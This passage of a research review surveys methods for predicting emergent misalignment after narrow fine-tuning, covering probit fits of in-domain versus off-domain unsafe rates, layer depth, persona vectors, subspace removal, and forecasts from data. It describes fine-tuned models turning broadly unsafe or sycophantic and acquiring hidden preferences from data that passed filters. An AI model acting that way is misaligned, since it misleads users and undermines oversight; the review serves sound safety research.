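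A plot of one rate against the other usually curves, because neither rate can go below 0% or above 100%. The probit transform removes those limits. It replaces a rate p with z = Φ⁻¹(p), the point on a standard normal distribution that has a share p of the distribution below it. A rate of 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1, and 2.3% becomes −2. Mukherjee and colleagues then fitted a straight line,

Φ⁻¹(off-domain rate) ≈ α + β Φ⁻¹(in-domain rate)

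A rate of 0% would give a z-score of minus infinity, so they calculate an adjusted rate of (k + 0.5)/(n + 1), where k is the number of unsafe replies out of n. With no unsafe replies out of 256, the adjusted rate is 0.19% and z = −2.89.

Suppose α is −0.8 and the slope β is 0.6. An in-domain rate of 84.1% has a z of 1, so the predicted z outside the domain is −0.8 + 0.6 = −0.2, which converts back to a rate of 42.1%. The table shows other rates and a second line with the same α and a slope of 0.4.

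| In-domain rate | z | Off-domain rate, slope 0.6 | Off-domain rate, slope 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3% | −2 | 2.3% | 5.5% |
| 15.9% | −1 | 8.1% | 11.5% |
| 50.0% | 0 | 21.2% | 21.2% |
| 84.1% | 1 | 42.1% | 34.5% |
| 97.7% | 2 | 65.5% | 50.0% |

For each pair of training and test domains, runs from all five models fell close to one line. For example, the R² was 0.97 for runs trained on medical advice and tested on home repairs. Some of this fit is unsurprising, because models trained at the lowest learning rates learn almost nothing and the behavior stays near its starting rate in both domains. Runs that learn more of a behavior also tend to show more of it everywhere. The forgetting experiments had the same problem when checkpoints from a single run were counted as separate points.

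Predicting a new model's behavior is harder. Mukherjee and colleagues fitted each line to four models and used it to predict the fifth. The median R² was 0.67 for unsafe behavior and 0.94 for sycophancy, with a typical error of about 10 percentage points for both. R² on new data is negative when the predictions are worse than guessing the new model's average every time. This happened in 7 of the 50 tests of unsafe behavior. The lowest R² was −6.81, for OLMo 3 trained on sports and tested on cooking. OLMo 3's cooking rates hardly varied, so an error of 14.3 points was enough to produce that score.

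A developer could therefore roughly estimate off-domain harm from in-domain replies alone, but only for a test domain in which somebody has already judged other fine-tuned models. All the test domains here consist of requests for advice. The line also depends on the training data. The insecure-code and medical models of Kaczér and colleagues behaved badly about equally often in their own domains but at different rates outside them, so no single line could fit both.

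The fitted line also depends on the rubric used to judge replies. When Mukherjee and colleagues re-scored 547,156 replies with the standard rubric for emergent misalignment, 4.3% counted as misaligned, compared with 25.4% counted as unsafe under their own rubric. The relationship was still close to linear, but a line fitted with one rubric would give badly wrong rates for the other. Each behavior probably needs its own line too, since Domingues and colleagues found that models with identical scores on the standard questions can differ on particular behaviors.

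### Moving along the line or changing it

A developer can reduce off-domain harm by lowering the in-domain rate, or by changing the relationship between the two rates so that the same in-domain rate comes with a lower off-domain rate. With the slope of 0.6 above, cutting the in-domain rate from 84.1% to 50% halves the off-domain rate, but the model also learns much less from the data. Stopping training early would have the same effect.

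Varying LoRA rank from 1 to 256 barely changed the slope, and neither did weight decay, so both mostly moved models along the line. This is evidence against the idea that restricting an update keeps its effects narrow.

The result is weaker evidence about distance itself, which Mukherjee and colleagues did not measure. A low-rank update can still move the weights far, and weight decay may have been too weak to restrict the movement much. With 2,048 examples in batches of 16, training takes 128 updates, each of which shrinks every weight by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the decay setting. At a learning rate of 0.0001 and the strongest decay they tried, 0.1, the total shrinkage is at most about 0.13%. In full fine-tuning, weight decay also pulls the weights toward zero rather than toward the starting model. Mukherjee and colleagues did not test KL penalties, which may change the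 line. In the medical experiment by Kaczér and colleagues, a weak KL penalty halved misalignment on unrelated questions without lowering the in-domain rate.

The depth of the layers that Mukherjee and colleagues trained did change the line. They updated only three consecutive layers at a time and froze the rest. For medical advice and home repairs, the slope was 0.63 when they trained the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained the last three. The last layers gave a lower slope for all ten pairs of domains in the unsafe experiments, and in 48 of 50 comparisons within a single model.

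A lower slope doesn't guarantee less harm, because the intercept can change too, so a shallower line can be higher at low in-domain rates, as in the table. Mukherjee and colleagues therefore also paired runs whose in-domain rates were within 2 points of each other. Across all pairs, training the last layers lowered the off-domain rate by a median of only about 2 points. When both runs had in-domain rates of at least 50%, the median reduction was 28 points, and the last-layer run had the lower off-domain rate in 94% of pairs.

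For sycophancy, the depth of the trained layers made almost no difference. With both sets of layers, models were about as sycophantic in new domains as in the training domain, giving lines close to y = x. Late-layer training can also limit how well useful learning transfers. When Mukherjee and colleagues trained a Qwen model to answer questions about Wikipedia passages, late-layer updates transferred less to other kinds of text and other languages.

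It is unclear why depth matters. Adding an "unsafe" direction to the activations of the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model produced the most unsafe replies at the middle layers, and the slope showed no consistent trend with depth.

### Directions in the activations

Activations are the numbers that a model computes at each layer as it processes text. The length of the change in them after fine-tuning is a distance that ignores direction, so a shift toward malice and a change in formatting can have the same length. Projecting the change onto a chosen direction measures how far the activations moved in that direction. With two activations and a harmful direction of (1, 0), the changes (3, 0), (0, 3) and (−3, 0) all have length 3, but their projections are 3, 0 and −3.

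A persona vector is a direction of this kind for a character trait. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025. According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), they compared a model's activations when it was prompted to show a trait, such as being evil, with its activations when it was prompted to suppress it. The resulting vectors predicted the personality shifts that narrow fine-tuning produced. A developer can compute such a vector before fine-tuning and then watch for movement along it. The directions seem to form very early in pretraining, since *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that vectors from early checkpoints could still steer the finished chat model.

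Measures that ignore the direction of the change have done less well. In Shenfeld and colleagues' toy experiment, the size of the activation change explained only about half of the variance in forgetting. In *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology*, Malhotra, Ambadkar and colleagues (2026) measured the shape of the cloud of points that a model's activations form. In three base models, the shape changed considerably early in fine-tuning, but the refusal rate on harmful prompts stayed near 2% to 3%. The comparison is not entirely fair, because a refusal rate that starts near zero has little room to fall, and these models' output probabilities did change.

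A direction that works for one dataset may not work for another. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, extracted misalignment directions from versions of OLMo 3.1 trained on different harmful data. The medical and financial directions were similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.77 (1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular), but the medical and insecure-code directions were almost perpendicular, at −0.04. Removing the medical model's own direction from its activations lowered its misaligned rate from 4.48% to 1.30%, while removing the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.28%. *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found a similar limit between models, where directions transferred from one small model to another changed the second model's behavior, but not specifically its misalignment.

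### Removing a persona subspace during training

An activation direction can correlate with misalignment without causing it. To test for causation, Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, looked for persona directions in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning. The model processed the same replies twice, once after a prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one that described the speaker as cautious, so any difference in the replies' activations had to come from the description. Nadaf kept the four strongest directions of difference in each of four subject areas, and these overlapped far more than random directions would.

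Let U be a matrix whose columns are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span such a subspace. During fine-tuning on harmful advice, Nadaf replaced the activations h at three layers with

h − UUᵀh

which removes everything along the subspace. The misaligned rate was 0.0%, compared with 27.7% after ordinary fine-tuning. When Nadaf removed a random subspace with the same number of dimensions, it was 27.5%. Adding the persona subspace to the activations of the original model, without any fine-tuning, produced up to 45.4% misaligned replies.

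These results are much stronger evidence than a correlation, but it is unclear what the intervention removed. The model also stopped learning the narrow behavior, and its score for following the harmful training data fell from 0.902 to zero. It may have lost the ability to take on any bad character. The random subspace probably carried a smaller share of the model's activity, and Nadaf did not test one that carried an equal share.

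Nadaf then removed the same subspace from the weight gradients, so that the trained weights could not change along it. The misaligned rate barely changed, at 26.6% compared with 26.7% without the restriction. This experiment also differed from the activation version in training only two kinds of weight matrix instead of seven. But such a restriction can fail simply because an early layer learns to write along some other direction and later layers turn that into movement along the persona subspace.

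Only 0.3% of the final weight change lay along the persona directions, and subtracting that part after training did not reduce broad misalignment. A direction that matters a great deal in the activations can therefore be almost absent from the weight change, so weight distance would hardly reflect it.

A feature of the activations can predict a change in behavior well and still be a poor target for controlling it. Nadaf reports that when Runjin Chen and colleagues penalized movement along a trait direction, the model learned the same trait through other directions. In another group's experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model, steering away from the persona direction during fine-tuning raised misalignment from 24% to 51%.

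### Predicting which prompts will change

Some predictors can be measured before fine-tuning starts. Li and colleagues took 822 real user prompts that leave room for a harmful answer and measured how far each prompt's activations in the starting model were from the average activations of the training prompts. This distance is between prompts, not models. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to the training data tended to get more harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. The correlation before fine-tuning was −0.07.

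The figure probably overstates somewhat how well the method works, because Li and colleagues averaged the prompts in groups of up to 20 and reported results from the best layer in each setting. For three of the datasets, open-ended prompts also tended to be closer to the training data, which might explain part of the effect. The method failed when they paraphrased the standard questions, with correlations from −0.23 to +0.07. So it can distinguish prompts with different meanings but can't predict how rewording a prompt affects the answer.

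In their study of what shapes emergent misalignment, Zhang and colleagues fitted a regression to predict how harmless the fine-tuned model's answers would be. Its inputs were the squared projections of each prompt's activations onto 150 random directions. With activations from the original chat model, the cross-validated R² was between 0.22 and 0.52. The typical error was 16 to 21 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 24 to 27 for always predicting the average score.

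The activations come from before fine-tuning, but the regression is fitted to the fine-tuned model's scores on other prompts. The method therefore can't forecast the effects of a new dataset until someone has trained a model on it and tested that model. The result does show that the starting model already contains information about which prompts are vulnerable.

Nadaf's gradient measurement estimates how much the first training step would raise the probability of a misaligned reply relative to an aligned one for each off-domain prompt. The estimates correlated at 0.77 to 0.80 with the actual changes after up to 375 steps. But the measurement has a related limit, because it mainly identified prompts that are easy to shift with any data. By this measure, ordinary chat data pushed the model toward misaligned replies slightly more than insecure code did, so it could not have been used to identify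 the dangerous dataset.

### Forecasts from the dataset

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, try to forecast the effect of a dataset without training on it. They run the dataset through the starting model and average the activations at the last token of each example. While the model answers test questions, they add this average m to its activations a at every layer:

a′ = a + c·m

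The number c sets the strength. The test data was text that seems unrelated to any preference but still gives one to a model trained on it. Keyword searches and a check by GPT-4o found nothing suspicious in this data. For one dataset, the method predicted that Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct would name the panda as its favorite animal 23.2% of the time after fine-tuning. The actual rate was 63.4%. The results for Qwen3-14B were as follows.

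| Preference | Before fine-tuning | Forecast | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The forecast was fairly close for two of the four, far too low for Reagan and in the wrong direction for New York. The method also ranked datasets poorly by their effect on safety. Of four datasets, two of harmless instructions and two of code, secure code caused the largest rise in unsafe answers but had only the third-highest forecast. Wang and colleagues tried values of c from 0 to 8 and reported the best result, but a developer might not be able to tell which value is best without already knowing the outcome. The method does use less computing time than fine-tuning, about 450 seconds for a Qwen3-14B forecast compared with 1,700 to 2,500.

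*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to read the data instead. Its benchmark has more than 5,000 questions about whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset would raise a given kind of failure, such as deception or sycophancy, by more than harmless fine-tuning does. It scores forecasts by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen case where the failure rose gets a higher forecast than one where it didn't. Guessing scores 0.5, and leading models that simply read examples and gave a probability scored between 0.48 and 0.65.

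A more structured method reached 0.80 on stronger models and new datasets. One language model inspects the dataset and writes a short report, and another rates how strongly the data pushes toward each failure. A small regression combines these ratings with how often the failure appeared in earlier fine-tuning runs and how often the target model already shows it. A dataset's highest rating for any failure correlated at 0.79 with the number of different failures it caused. The method does not require measuring distance or having access to the target model's weights.

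The benchmark measures failures with multiple-choice questions, which are only a proxy for open-ended behavior. Filtering real training data with the forecasts often reduced misalignment on the multiple-choice test, but the benefit in open-ended conversations was unclear. The researchers also tested only supervised fine-tuning, on datasets of 1,000 examples. Predicting behavior by reading the data may fail altogether on datasets like the panda one, where the text contains no clue to the resulting behavior.

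### Comparing the predictors

The R² values from these experiments can't be ranked against each other, because R² depends on how much the outcomes vary as well as on the size of the predictor's errors. If a predictor's typical error is 10 points, R² is 0.89 when the outcomes have a standard deviation of 30 points, but 0.31 when the standard deviation is 12 points. This may be why Mukherjee and colleagues got such different R² values for unsafe behavior and sycophancy with nearly the same typical error.

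What is being predicted also differs between experiments. The results for weight distance and KL concern forgetting, not harm. Some predictors compare fine-tuning runs, while others compare prompts within a single model. A method that finds vulnerable prompts well may be unable to distinguish a dangerous dataset from a safe one.

| Predictor | What it needs | When available | Tested on | Best result | Known failure |
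|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight distance | Both sets of weights | During or after training | Forgetting in a toy image network | R² of 0.58, with the spectral norm | A broadly misaligned model can be closer to the start than a narrowly misaligned one |
| KL on training prompts | Both models' output probabilities | During or after training | Forgetting in a toy network and language models | R² of 0.96 in the toy network, 0.71 in language models | At a KL of about 0.1, changes in general ability ranged from +0.1 to −11.0 points |
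| Overlap Score | Gradients on safe replies, and the finished weights | After training | Harmful compliance in two small models | Separated risky data from most benign data under full fine-tuning | No clear relationship under LoRA |
| In-domain behavior, Mukherjee and colleagues | Judged in-domain replies, and a line fitted to other models | After training | Five models and two traits | Median R² on new models of 0.94 for sycophancy, 0.67 for unsafe behavior | R² of −6.81 for one model and pair of domains |
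| Movement along a persona vector | Activations of both models, and prompts that bring out the trait | During or after training | Personality shifts after narrow fine-tuning | Predicted the shifts | Misalignment directions can differ between datasets |
| Prompt's distance from the training data, Li and colleagues | Starting model's activations | Before training | 822 user prompts in 12 settings | Average rank correlation of −0.73 | Close to zero for most paraphrases |
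| Regression on prompt activations, Zhang and colleagues | Starting model's activations, and the fine-tuned model's scores on other prompts | Activations before training, regression only afterwards | Two 32-billion-parameter Qwen models | R² of 0.52 | R² of 0.22 in one setting, and no forecast for a new dataset |
| Adding the data's average activations, Wang and colleagues | Dataset, starting model and test questions | Before training | Preferences and safety in up to three models | Forecast of 25.8%, observed 30.0% | Forecast of 22.0%, observed 98.4% |
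| Language model reading the data, Chen and colleagues | Dataset, and results from earlier runs on other data | Before training | 426 cases with five new models | AUROC of 0.80 | Unclear benefit in open-ended conversations |
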